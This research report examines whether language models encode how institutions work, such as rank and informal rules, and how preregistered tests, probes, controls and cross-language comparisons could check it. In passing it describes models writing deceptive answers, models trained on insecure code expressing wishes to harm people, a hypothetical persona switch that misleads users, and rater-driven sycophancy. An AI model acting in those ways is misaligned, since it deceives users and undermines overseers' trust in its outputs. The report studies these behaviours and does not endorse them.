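# Do language models encode the structure of human institutions and organisations, and how can this be tested?

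## Why text might carry the structure of institutions

Large language models are computer programs that learn to write by processing enormous quantities of text. Much of that text comes from institutions and the people who deal with them, including court rulings, ministry regulations, managers' memos, meeting minutes and customer complaints. A model that learns from this material picks up facts about institutions, for instance that an appeal court can overturn a trial court. It is much less clear whether it also learns how institutions work from the inside. An encyclopaedia can list the ranks of an army, but a new lieutenant also has to learn how to tell a major that his plan is wrong, and when to keep quiet. If models learn some of that too, a model that advises a ministry might have habits of deference that nobody chose to give it.

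### How developers make a language model

Developers make a model in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Modern training sets run to trillions of tokens, according to *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025), which describes an open one. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. If the text is a question, the model may answer it or add more questions, because web pages do both.

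In post-training, the developer turns the base model into an assistant by training it further on sample answers and people's ratings of its output, so that it follows instructions and the developer's rules. This stage also sets the character, or persona, that users normally meet. A model's tendency to agree with a boss could therefore come from office correspondence in the pretraining text or from raters who preferred polite answers.

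As a model processes a text, each layer computes a long list of numbers for each token. These numbers, called activations, carry whatever information the model has extracted from the text so far. Researchers can record them and check whether they show, for example, which speaker is senior.

Experiments on models also produce more text than people can grade, so researchers often have another model, called an LLM judge, grade it. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) used a large model to sort web pages into types, then trained small models to imitate its labels across 200 billion tokens. Rank is harder to label than page type. *The Shape of Power* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) had native speakers and several models label 100 scenes from French and Egyptian Arabic films, and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is roughly chance. For the difference in power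 between two characters, agreement among the French annotators was 0.57, and agreement between them and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was 0.32. For Arabic, the figures were 0.44 and 0.23. People did not agree especially well either, but a study that relies only on an LLM judge to label hierarchy risks measuring it wrongly.

### Institutions, organisations and their rules

The usual definitions come from the economist Douglass North, whose Nobel lecture, *Economic Performance through Time* (1993), defines institutions as "the humanly devised constraints that structure human interaction". They include formal constraints such as laws and constitutions, informal ones such as norms and conventions, and the ways people enforce both. North's *Institutions* (1991) also counts taboos, customs and traditions as informal constraints. Organisations are groups of people with a common purpose, such as firms,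 ministries and trade unions. North compares institutions to the rules of a game and organisations to its players.

A permit office shows the two sorts of rule at work. The official procedure has the applicant file a form, pay a fee and wait up to thirty days while the staff deal with applications in order of arrival. Regular applicants know another procedure. They bring the file in person on a Tuesday, when the deputy who really decides is at her desk, they never mention that the deadline has passed, and in some countries they leave an envelope. Nobody wrote this down, yet a newcomer who follows only the official version may wait for months. (An informal payment for a permit is one of the cases that Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, put to models in nine languages.)

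Scholars dispute where to draw the line between formal and informal rules. In *Formal and informal institutions*, Hodgson (2025) prefers to call a rule formal if a legal system enforces it, whether or not it is written down. The deputy's private checklist would then be informal even though it is on paper. This report is about what text carries, so whether a rule is written matters more than whether it is legally enforced. Here, an informal rule means an unwritten one that members follow.

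Drawing on Friedrich Hayek, North also held that a society stores the experience of past generations partly in its language, alongside its technology and its ways of doing things. Powdthavee extends this idea to language models, proposing that where official rules are unreliable, people develop workarounds and talk about them for generations, and that this talk ends up in training data. This account of how institutions shape training data is a conjecture. North was writing about people who grow up in a society, which teaches them more than reading its documents would.

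### Models as social technologies

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) did a good deal to shape the current form of the question. The article, published in *Science* by a political scientist, a psychologist, a statistician and a sociologist, argues that large models are cultural and social technologies rather than intelligent agents in the making. It groups them with writing and print, and also with markets, bureaucracies and elections, which it describes as ways of handling information that no single person could handle. A price condenses many facts about production into one number, which is all a buyer needs. A ministry does something similar when it sorts a population into categories. These summaries are lossy, meaning that they keep some features and drop the rest, so nobody can reconstruct the original from them.

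On this account, a language model is a lossy summary of its training text that can rearrange its contents when users ask. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is indirectly dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's output.

Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, take the comparison with bureaucracy further. They use "coarse-graining", a term from complexity science, to mean a simplified representation that keeps the main features of something complicated. Rank among macaques is one example. The animals exchange signals of submission, and the pattern of signals roughly records who would beat whom, so no animal has to remember every fight. Among humans, the choice of summary creates winners and losers. When grain in nineteenth-century Chicago was sorted into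 a few broad grades, the owners of the grain elevators learned to blend good grain with poor so that the mixture just qualified for a better grade, at the expense of the farmers who had sold it to them. Farrell and Shalizi expect that models will also leave out details whose loss hurts some people more than others, and that the people hurt may struggle to say what happened.

None of this entails that a model has an institution's structure inside it. A price summarises an economy without describing how any firm is organised. *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (Shalizi, 2025) compares models to a library catalogue, which can put readers in touch with authors without containing information about how publishers run, and notes that the argument does not depend on the models' "innards". Shalizi comes closer to saying that models contain such structure when he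 writes that they have learned nearly all the formulas and templates of the traditions they draw on, and that people immersed in a tradition often follow its formulas without ever having put them into words. Still, someone can know the formula for a deferential letter without knowing who owes deference to whom. We need an argument about prediction to show that models learn these relationships as well as the formulas.

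### From predicting text to tracking rank

When Anna emails her colleague Ben, whether she opens with "Send me the figures" or "Would you have a moment to look at the figures?" depends partly on which of them is senior. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people use the blunt form 80 per cent of the time when they write to a junior and 20 per cent of the time when they write to a superior. Without information about who is senior, a predictor can do no better than give each form even odds, for an average error of one bit per message on the standard logarithmic measure. With that information, the average error falls to 0.72 bits. Pretraining favours reductions in error of this kind, over trillions of tokens.

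Nobody hands the model an organisation chart, so it would have to infer the ranks from the text so far. With r standing for who outranks whom:

P(next words | text so far) = Σ_r P(next words | r, text so far) × P(r | text so far)

The last term is a running estimate of the hierarchy. After one blunt message from Anna, the probability that she is the senior rises from 50 to 80 per cent, and the probability that her next message will be blunt rises to 68 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

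A model would predict the next line of other documents a little better if it made finer distinctions, including between who gives orders and who has the authority to give them. In a memo chain, an instruction from a director tends to draw "will do", while the same instruction from another department may draw "I'll need to check with my manager". Minutes record that the chair ruled and the members noted. When a permit is quashed because the official had no power to grant it, the court explains who may decide what. Complaints are often about an employee who exceeded their authority.

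The argument assumes that rank leaves traces in wording, and there is good evidence that it does. In *Echoes of Power*, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Lee and colleagues (2011) analysed more than 240,000 exchanges between Wikipedia editors and 50,389 between justices and lawyers at the US Supreme Court. They ignored the content and counted only classes of function words, such as articles, prepositions and pronouns. People with less power echoed the other party's use of these words more than powerful people did, and people in general echoed the powerful more. When an editor was promoted to administrator, the pattern changed in both the editor's messages and the replies. Readers do not notice these patterns, which are averages over many exchanges, so one short memo may contain little evidence of rank.

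The usual test bed for office life is the email archive of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. *Dialog Structure Through the Lens of Gender, Gender Environment, and Power* (2017) describes how researchers used the company's organisation charts to place 1,518 employees on 65 levels. This gives 13,724 pairs of superior and subordinate, which can be used to check guesses about rank made from the text. *Author Commitment and Social Power* (2018) uses the same pairs to test whether people in junior positions hedge more, as older sociolinguistic work had suggested. Atif and colleagues cite a 2011 study that inferred hierarchy from linguistic patterns in the emails.

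The argument also assumes that training on prediction leads a model to form the running estimate. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, using small models and artificial sequences whose source had hidden states. They could read a probability for each hidden state from the activations, updated with each token, even though the models were trained only to predict the next token. In a follow-up, *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) used sequences shaped by several hidden processes at once, and the models kept a separate estimate for each. This is closer to the case of an email, where rank, topic, mood and deadline all affect the wording.

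*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) extended the test to text resembling ordinary prose. One model wrote the text while Jerpelea nudged its activations, at every token, in one of eight directions. The direction was the hidden variable, which stayed the same with 95 per cent probability and otherwise moved to a neighbour on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a second, small model from scratch on about 102 million tokens of this text. A linear read-out of its activations identified the current direction 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for blind guessing and 76.2 per cent for an ideal observer who knew the process fully. A control model, whose training text jumped between the same eight directions at random, still reached about 52 per cent, so most of the success came from recognising how each state affects the text and only a little from learning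 the rule that connects the states, which is the part of interest for institutions. Because Jerpelea planted the variable, the study also leaves open how often natural text contains one so tidy.

A model can also predict well without any of this. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that, for some sources of text, a standard next-token predictor can work from an internal summary that is less than a full estimate of the hidden state. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted them accurately, even for solar systems that were not in its training data. They then trained it a little further to output the gravitational force on a planet. The forces it gave were inaccurate, and the law of gravity they implied did not resemble Newton's and changed depending on which part of the data was used.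 The model had learned a collection of shortcuts that worked for orbits.

With Anna's emails, a model can also take a shortcut by learning to repeat each writer's earlier tone. This alone yields the whole improvement from 50 to 68 per cent, with no notion of rank. Rank becomes useful when there is no earlier tone to copy, for instance in predicting how a third colleague who has not yet written will address Anna.

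### What the documents leave out

Even a perfect reader of documents would learn only what people wrote down. Farrell and Shalizi quote the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who held that explicit central coordination may be only a small part of how a bureaucracy coordinates. The rest comes from people adjusting to one another, and much of that presumably happens in corridors and on the telephone. Unspoken disagreement is even harder to detect. If staff follow a rule against contradicting the director in public, the minutes show no objection and look exactly like those of a meeting where everybody agreed.

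A custom about how to write to a superior shows in every letter, whether or not anybody states it, but a custom of mentioning certain things only face to face leaves almost no trace in text. The open collection of Kandpal and colleagues includes 40 million pages of American court decisions and the debates of the House of Commons since 1918, which are formal records. It also includes discussions of proposed software changes and Ubuntu project chat logs going back to 2004, in which people adjust to one another in writing. Internal company email is rarely made public. Enron's became public because a federal regulator released it during an investigation. Farrell and colleagues point out that models tend to be most accurate about situations that are common in their training data, so a custom specific to one permit office would probably be lost in an average of all offices.

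What organisations publish about themselves tends to flatter them. Wettig and colleagues' types of web page include the press release and the organisation's "About" page, which they describe as unverified and possibly self-promoting. Pages behind a login or a paywall appear only as fragments. Farrell and Shalizi note that officials whose careers are at stake can also direct subordinates to write internal documents that make their superiors look good.

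Complaint and satire distort in the other direction. The same classification has categories for user reviews and comment sections, where people with a grievance have more reason to write than people whose permits arrived on time. A comic novel about a ministry exaggerates its pettiness for comic effect. There is little reason to expect flattery and mockery to cancel out, because they concern different things. Reviews cover the queue, which press releases omit, but not how the board reaches decisions.

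*Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of how text can differ from the institutions it describes. GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok each divided a social budget for Spain and for Germany, and all four departed in similar ways from the real structure of European welfare spending. The proposed explanation is that models mirror public debate, in which housing and youth unemployment get far more attention than contributory pensions and routine healthcare. Because the models were asked to allocate money, not to describe existing budgets, part of the gap may reflect a view about what governments ought to spend.

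When the models in Atif and colleagues' film study mislabelled a character's power, they most often labelled coercion and the power to reward as legitimate authority. A model might well make this mistake because it learned about hierarchy mainly from official prose, or because post-training taught it to describe people charitably. Film labels alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

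## How to state the claim so that a test can fail

The claim that language models encode institutions could mean that a chatbot can explain what a magistrate does, or that a team of chatbots has come to run like a magistrates' court. Anyone can check the first in a minute, but the result is not evidence for or against the second. A useful test needs a narrower claim and some idea of what we would see if that claim were false.

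Early research on ape language went wrong because few researchers ran control conditions or asked what a more boring explanation would predict. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes how psychologists in the 1960s and 1970s tried to teach apes to sign. When a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", people took it as evidence that she could combine words. Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange with another chimp, Nim, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs. Nim's famous sixteen-sign "sentence" was a string of pleas for an orange. Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in research on whether AI systems scheme against people. Studies of office behaviour can make the same mistakes, because a model trained on millions of memos will write something that sounds like an office in almost any office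 scenario.

### Five claims

The phrase covers at least five claims, each of which asserts more than the one before:

1. Description: the model can describe how an institution works, including its informal rules.
2. Unprompted behaviour: the model follows those informal rules when nobody has told it to.
3. Representation: the model's activations carry institutional relations, such as who outranks whom.
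4. Causal use: those representations produce the behaviour.
5. Collective organisation: the model, or a group of copies of it, is itself organised like an institution.

To test whether a model can describe an institution, a researcher can ask it about the institution's informal rules and compare its answers with what members report. The model fails if it can recite the official procedure for getting a permit but gets nothing right about the unofficial one.

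A model that passes a test of knowledge may still not use that knowledge. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) found that models made the right link to a cultural identity 22 to 63 percentage points less often when they had to use it in a decision than when they were asked about the link itself. Base models showed the gap too. *The Culture Within* (2026) found that models often recognise a country's documented customs in a multiple-choice question but leave them out when they write freely. In free writing, three models did better on English-speaking countries than on others by 22 to 26 points. In multiple choice, the difference was at most 11 points and one model showed none, so a questionnaire alone would have missed most of the problem.

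Unprompted behaviour therefore needs its own test, in which the prompt gives each person's role but not the rule for how to treat them. If the model treats a director and an intern alike, the claim fails. A model that defers when instructed to has shown only what Summerfield and colleagues would call a capability, not a propensity. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) provides some evidence of propensity. Most models reproduced the human tendency for speakers of unequal status to adapt their language to each other, though the asymmetry was weaker than in humans.

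It also matters whether the model learned the rule in training or during the test. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) used rules that are very unlikely to be in any training data, such as writing "brimble" for "because". A newcomer agent discussed exam questions with two others, who answered "No response." whenever it broke the hidden rule. With only a memory of past discussions, the newcomer largely failed to learn the rule. Extra machinery for inferring rules helped, but the newcomer then also copied the group's meaningless quirks. If models are this bad at learning a strange rule from others' reactions, a model that follows a familiar office rule from the first message probably learned it in training.

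Even consistent deference would not show that the model represents rank. It might be responding to the word "Director", much as the planetary model of Vafa and colleagues predicted orbits without having learned the law of gravity. The usual test for representation is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. If a probe trained on some organisations can identify the senior person in others from texts without job titles, that is good evidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a flexible enough probe can score well by exploiting noise, so the researcher should also train it on scrambled ranks and check that it fails. If a probe finds nothing, the model may still represent rank. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports tasks where adding a vector to the activations produced the right behaviour, although applying the model's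 own output layer to those activations did not reveal the relevant information.

A successful probe may also be reading information that the model doesn't use when it writes. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that reads truth from the activations of Google's Gemma 2 while the model follows an instruction to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many components, few of which are active at once. They deleted some components and counted how many True/False answers flipped. Deleting components that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped up to 27 per cent of answers. Deleting the same number of components that mattered only to the probe flipped 6 per cent, and deleting random ones flipped 1 per cent. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*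 (2026) found a similar split for hierarchies of concepts, which are not social ranks. In one of four models, the hierarchy was often readable but had little influence on the model's output. To support the claim that a model uses its record of rank, a researcher has to change that record and see the deference change while the text stays coherent.

A model could use a record of rank to write a deferential junior character even though nothing inside the model gives or obeys orders, just as a novelist can use a detailed idea of a royal court in every scene without being a court. A claim of collective organisation is about how the model's parts or copies interact.

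Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, propose three tests of whether a group has a norm, none of which assumes a human-like psychology. First, the members' behaviour must become more uniform. Second, the uniformity must depend on how members react to one another, so that it normally disappears if they can no longer reward or punish. Third, if the experiment restarts under similar conditions, the group must be able to settle on a different behaviour. Human customs can be arbitrary in this way. In data from over 300 Indian villages, almost all landowners and labourers within a village split crops on the same terms, but villages with similar soil and rainfall used different terms. High-frequency traders, by contrast, all move towards the highest speed that technology allows, because no alternative is stable in that market.

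Anagnou and Salge apply the tests to an experiment in which 24 agents, paired at random, earned points for choosing the same name from a list of ten. Each population settled on a shared name, and the name varied between runs, so this counts as a norm. In a follow-up with two words to choose from, populations above a certain size always chose the same word if they reached agreement, which fails the last test. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand simulated ones, depending on the model and the words. Even a clear pass would be only a start, since an organisation also needs roles and a way to decide who may do what.

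### Rival explanations

Four other explanations can produce institutional-looking behaviour, and more than one may be at work in the same experiment.

The model may just be doing what the prompt asks. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, reran Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which several confederates give the same wrong answer about the length of a line before the real participant speaks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B never followed the majority when the prompt presented the exercise as a routine group task. When the prompt called it a replication of Asch, the model conformed 83 per cent of the time, and 39 per cent when invented strings of symbols replaced the lines. Two Llama models stayed near zero throughout. Bose leaves open whether the model took the name as an instruction or reproduced a result it knew from textbooks. Lin (2025) points out in *From Prompts to Constructs*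 that a vague prompt may lead the model to answer a different question, while a very explicit one measures how well it follows instructions. Even the words "senior" and "junior" give the model some hint of the expected answer.

A prompt that assigns the model a role may produce one meek character who agrees with everybody. In Bose's experiment, when the prompt named the experiment, adding one sentence that described the agent as warm, cooperative and fond of group harmony raised the larger Llama model's conformity from 0.4 to 46 per cent. Simulations of whole societies can have the same problem. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026), a study of polarisation among simulated people, found that removing the agents' persona descriptions changed the collective outcome significantly, while removing the public biographies that other agents saw did not.

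Stereotypes about individuals are harder to exclude. In this report, deference means moving towards someone's judgement because of their standing, not because of evidence. But a model that associates seniority with competence may give way because it treats a senior person's opinion as evidence. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), for instance, the effect of rank labels vanished when the weaker model got the senior label. Anagnou and Salge discuss an experiment by Bito and colleagues that partly separates these two reasons for giving way. Models voted in a simulated meeting on questions with no correct answer, after colleagues had argued for the other side. They conformed more when the colleagues supposedly had extra information. But five of the six models also responded to social pressure, such as a named ballot or a vote that would count in a performance review, neither of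 which is evidence for the colleagues' view.

Finally, post-training may have added the habit. Raters tend to reward agreement, and Lin cites models that endorsed both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert". Such a model would look respectful towards seniors, but a test with juniors would find it equally respectful towards them. But post-training sharply reduced conformity in Gemma 2 and Llama 3 in a study by Zhu and colleagues that Anagnou and Salge describe. Only a comparison with the base model can show whether post-training increased or reduced the habit.

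### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop the single-character explanation in *The Persona Selection Model*, a post from the AI company Anthropic. They argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate a huge range of characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly deal with that character. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical discussion of the idea, calls the Assistant a "privileged persona".

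In its formal version, the persona selection model treats each post-training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. If the example pairs a request x with a reply y, characters who would have given that reply gain weight:

P(character | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, character) × P(character)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a meek character lets a user's mistake pass 80 per cent of the time, a frank one does so 20 per cent of the time, and both start out equally likely. After two examples in which the Assistant lets a mistake pass, the odds are 16 to 1 in favour of the meek character. Raters who like polite answers could select a deferential character this way without rewarding deference to a boss. Marks and colleagues think the strictest reading, on which post-training only reweights characters, is probably too strong.

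Models trained to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests go on to express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. The persona account's explanation is that malicious characters are more likely to write such code. When the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, writing it is not evidence of malice, and the wider change in behaviour does not appear. In a shorter statement, the *persona selection model*, Anthropic is confident that the account captures an important part of current assistants' behaviour, but less sure how complete it is or whether it will stay accurate.

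A simulated character can show much of the behaviour that an institutional pattern requires. A well-simulated analyst knows office etiquette, so it keeps quiet in front of the director and speaks freely to the intern. Rank-dependent behaviour is therefore not evidence against the persona account. That account conflicts with the claim about collective organisation but not with the claim about representation, since a model that simulates an employee well probably has to keep track of who outranks whom.

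Marks and colleagues give a hypothetical example of behaviour that a set of characters alone could not explain. A model can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. The developer trains it to answer questions well but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The user is then misled although neither character lies, because Bob does not know the answer and Alice is never asked. A ministry can mislead callers in the same way if its switchboard sends awkward enquiries to a new clerk, and interviews with the staff would not reveal it.

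A collective pattern would have to be unpredictable from tests of each character alone, persist when one character replaced another in the same role, and change when the connections between roles changed. The experiments on names nearly meet the first condition. Populations favoured particular names even though single agents did not, and in the follow-up, interaction sometimes reversed the agents' individual preference. The pattern still comes from how each agent responds to the others. For the largest populations in the follow-up, the researchers ran simulations using response probabilities they had measured once in each model. Patterns in human institutions also come only from people responding to one another.

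### A worked example: juniors do not contradict seniors

Anna and Ben, the colleagues from the email example, are in a budget meeting. Anna says a contract costs 84,000 euros, but the spreadsheet in front of Ben shows 48,000. The model writes Ben's reply, and the researcher records whether it contains the correct figure. Across versions of the prompt, Anna is Ben's junior, his equal or his director, and she makes the mistake either in front of the department or in private. Ben is always a middle manager, so a stereotype of timid juniors cannot explain a difference between versions. The prompt gives job titles and does not mention etiquette.

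Suppose Ben corrects a junior Anna in public 90 per cent of the time and a senior Anna 60 per cent, a gap of 30 points. In private the figures are 92 and 85, a gap of 7. If the informal rule is against contradicting superiors in public, the relevant measure is the difference between the two gaps, 23 points. A model that has learned only that directors tend to be right would show much the same gap in both settings, because an audience does not change what the contract costs.

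| Explanation | Predicted result | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Asked about such meetings, the model gives the rule and its exceptions as office workers report them | Its account does not match theirs |
| Unprompted behaviour | Ben corrects a senior Anna less often, mainly in public | The gap is absent, or no larger in public |
| Representation | A probe trained on other organisations reads who is senior from texts without titles | The probe learns scrambled ranks equally well |
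| Causal use | Reversing rank in the activations changes whom Ben corrects | Only the probe's reading changes |
| Collective organisation | Groups of copies adopt the rule in some runs and not others, and their reactions to one another keep it going | Every run ends the same way, or reactions never mattered |
| Obedience to the prompt | The gap appears only if the prompt hints at etiquette or names the experiment | The gap remains under neutral wording |
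| A single meek character | Ben is equally reticent whatever Anna's rank | The same Ben corrects a junior and not a director |
| Stereotypes about individuals | The gap is similar in public and private, and closes if Ben is the recognised expert | The gap persists although everyone knows Ben is the expert |
| Habits from post-training | The base model shows no gap | The base model shows the same gap |

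This design cannot distinguish a model that has learned the rule from one that is simulating an employee who knows it. For unprompted behaviour, the distinction may not matter much. The design also cannot provide evidence of collective organisation, because Anna and the department are lines of text that never react to what Ben does. Anagnou and Salge call this kind of pattern an "emulated regularity". The model reproduces a human habit without the social pressure that sustained it among people.

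### What to fix before collecting data

Whether 23 points is a lot depends on what people do, so the study needs a human baseline. Bose fixed the human figures in advance, including a conformity rate of about 37 per cent for Asch. No classic study supplies a figure for Ben and Anna, so researchers would have to put the same scenario to people with office jobs. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and how their test differed from the model's. These requirements apply here too. The choice of people also matters, since nurses and programmers may have quite different ideas about correcting a superior. Either group may also be braver in a questionnaire than in a meeting.

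The obvious control is the same meeting between equals. A second version could replace the job titles with meaningless grades, to check whether a difference in labels is enough to produce a gap. A third could use an invented rule, like those Wynn and colleagues used, that no model can have learned in pretraining. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* recommends removing a persona as another control, and repeating the experiment with differently worded personas.

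Researchers also have to decide which models their claim covers. Developers sometimes update a model without notice, and Lin warns that a study that spans an update may be comparing two different systems. The plan should therefore name exact versions and settings, and include a base model alongside its post-trained counterpart where both are available. A thousand replies from one model give a precise estimate for that model under those prompts, but they are not equivalent to replies from a thousand participants. A claim about language models in general requires testing several model families.

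A model's account of itself is a poor primary outcome. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that a model's statements about itself predicted its behaviour less well than other models' statements about themselves did. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), models left room for personal preference in 33 per cent of answers about what they would do, but in only 15 per cent of answers about what is appropriate. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that models' stated preferences often differ from their choices in concrete situations. A better measure is whether Ben's reply contains the figure 48,000, which a program can check without an LLM judge. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) describes the standard requirement that a test correlate with tests of similar things and not with tests of different ones. If the gap measures deference, it should therefore correlate with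 other signs of deference but not with general politeness.

Small changes in wording can hide the effect being tested. Lin describes a study in which relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' moral preferences. Since extra runs cost almost nothing, a researcher could also try dozens of phrasings and report only the one that worked. Registering the phrasings and the analysis beforehand guards against this. The registration should also state the smallest gap that would count as support. Otherwise the claim is very unlikely to fail, because with enough replies even a one-point gap becomes statistically significant.

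## Comparing languages whose speakers live under different institutions

Researchers can compare languages whose speakers already live under different institutions, since they cannot change a country's institutions and observe the effect on its language. A Danish driver who disputes a fine can usually expect a fair hearing. Where hearings are slow and depend on personal connections, drivers have more reason to bribe the officer and to talk about bribery as normal. If such talk leaves patterns in a language, a model's answers should differ most between languages whose speakers' institutions differ most.

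Powdthavee tested this prediction in two preregistered studies, publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. He explains why moral judgements should depend on institutions by combining North's account of informal rules with a result from the economists Lipsey and Lancaster. They showed in 1956 that when one condition for an ideal outcome fails, following the other ideal rules can make things worse. For example, tax evasion is plainly wrong if taxes pay for schools, but easier to excuse if officials steal the money.

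### Nine languages and three sorts of dilemma

The languages were Danish, Japanese, English, Chinese, Swahili, Hindi, Thai, Indonesian and Bengali. Powdthavee gave each a score on three published indices, which cover perceived corruption, the rule of law and press freedom. On the corruption index, where higher means cleaner, Danish scored 89 and Bengali 23. He put the indices on a common scale and calculated the institutional distance between languages i and j as if they were two points in a room:

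distance(i, j) = √[(c_i − c_j)² + (l_i − l_j)² + (f_i − f_j)²]

Here c, l and f are the scores for corruption, law and press freedom. Nine languages make 36 pairs.

In fifteen dilemmas about institutions, people paid off officials, defied the authorities to protest, reported wrongdoing at work, favoured relatives and friends over better candidates, or evaded tax. Nine control dilemmas were about private life, such as pretending to be ill to get out of a friend's party. The second study used an explicit and an ambiguous version of each institutional dilemma. In one dilemma, a police officer stops a driver who has done nothing wrong and offers to settle the matter for a small payment. In the explicit version, the driver knows that contesting the charge is "costly, time-consuming, and rarely successful". In the ambiguous version, "some cases are resolved successfully, while others are not".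 The driver pays in both versions, and the model rates how acceptable the decision is from 1 to 5.

Six models from 2024 and 2025 gave the ratings: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3 and Grok 3. For each dilemma, Powdthavee averaged the ratings in each language and took the standard deviation of the nine averages. A larger standard deviation means the ratings depend more on the language.

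### What the two studies found

Study 1 used only explicit dilemmas and controls, and its 48,128 ratings did not support the hypothesis. The average spread was 0.188 points for institutional dilemmas and 0.200 for controls. Differences between language pairs did not correlate significantly with institutional distance (r = 0.376, p = .101). Language as a whole accounted for less than 0.2 per cent of the variation in ratings.

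Powdthavee's explanation is that post-training has taught models a standard response to bribery and corruption, and that naming an institution's failure triggers that response in every language. Study 2 therefore added the ambiguous versions. Its main preregistered prediction was that these would produce more spread than the explicit ones. The average spread was 0.18 for the ambiguous versions and 0.15 for the explicit ones, a difference in the predicted direction but not statistically significant (p = .086).

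A secondary comparison, also specified in advance, tested each type of dilemma against controls. Ambiguous dilemmas had more spread than controls, by 1.108 standard deviations (p = .007), while explicit dilemmas did not differ significantly from controls (d = 0.597, p = .142). Powdthavee treats this contrast as the central finding, but a significant result for one type and a non-significant result for the other do not establish that the two types differ, and the direct comparison between them was not significant.

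The spread also varied greatly between dilemmas. Among the ambiguous ones, the bribe to the traffic officer had the largest spread, 0.341, while a manager's decision to hire a relative had only 0.040. Hindi was consistently the most permissive language in institutional dilemmas, although four of the other eight have similar or worse corruption scores. Thai was fairly permissive in ambiguous dilemmas but much stricter in explicit ones.

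The correlations with institutional distance were as follows:

| Dilemmas | Study 1, nine languages | Study 2, nine languages | Study 2, without Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | not used | 0.158 (p = .206) | 0.517 (p = .033) |
| Explicit | 0.376 (p = .101) | −0.277 | −0.243 |
| Control | 0.114 | −0.050 | −0.118 |

The ambiguous dilemmas show no reliable link across all nine languages. A link appears when Chinese is excluded, but Powdthavee chose to exclude it after seeing the data. He calls the eight-language result hypothesis-generating until a study that specifies the exclusion in advance replicates it.

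For explicit dilemmas, the correlation went from 0.376 in Study 1 to −0.277 in Study 2. Both studies used the same languages and indices, though the dilemmas and model versions may have differed. This change of 0.65 is larger than the gap that is supposed to reveal the hidden institutional signal, which is the 0.44 difference between ambiguous and explicit dilemmas in Study 2.

### A Mantel test by hand

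Language pairs overlap, so they are not independent data points. If models happen to be lenient in Hindi, all eight pairs that include Hindi will show a large difference. The Mantel test (Mantel, 1967) accounts for this by shuffling whole languages instead of individual pairs.

In an invented example, four languages have institutional scores of 6 for A, 5 for B, 2 for C and 0 for D, where higher is better. A model's average rating for paying the officer is 2.0 in A, 2.2 in B, 2.5 in C and 2.6 in D.

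| Pair | Institutional distance | Difference in rating (tenths of a point) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| A and C | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| A and D | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| B and C | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| B and D | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| C and D | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The products add up to 89, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.886. The test then keeps the institutional scores fixed, reassigns the four ratings among the languages, and adds up the products again. If C and D swap ratings, for example, the total falls to 85. There are 24 possible orders, including the original, and three of them give a total of 89 or more. The p-value is therefore 3/24, or 0.125, so even a correlation of 0.886 is not significant with four languages. Ratings for nine languages can be arranged in 362,880 ways, and Powdthavee used 10,000 random shuffles.

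One of those three orders is the reverse of what the theory predicts. It assigns 2.6 to A, 2.5 to B, 2.2 to C and 2.0 to D, so the answers are most tolerant of bribery in the languages whose speakers have the best institutions. Its total of 91 is still a perfect correlation, because the test checks only whether large differences in institutions go with large differences in answers and ignores the direction.

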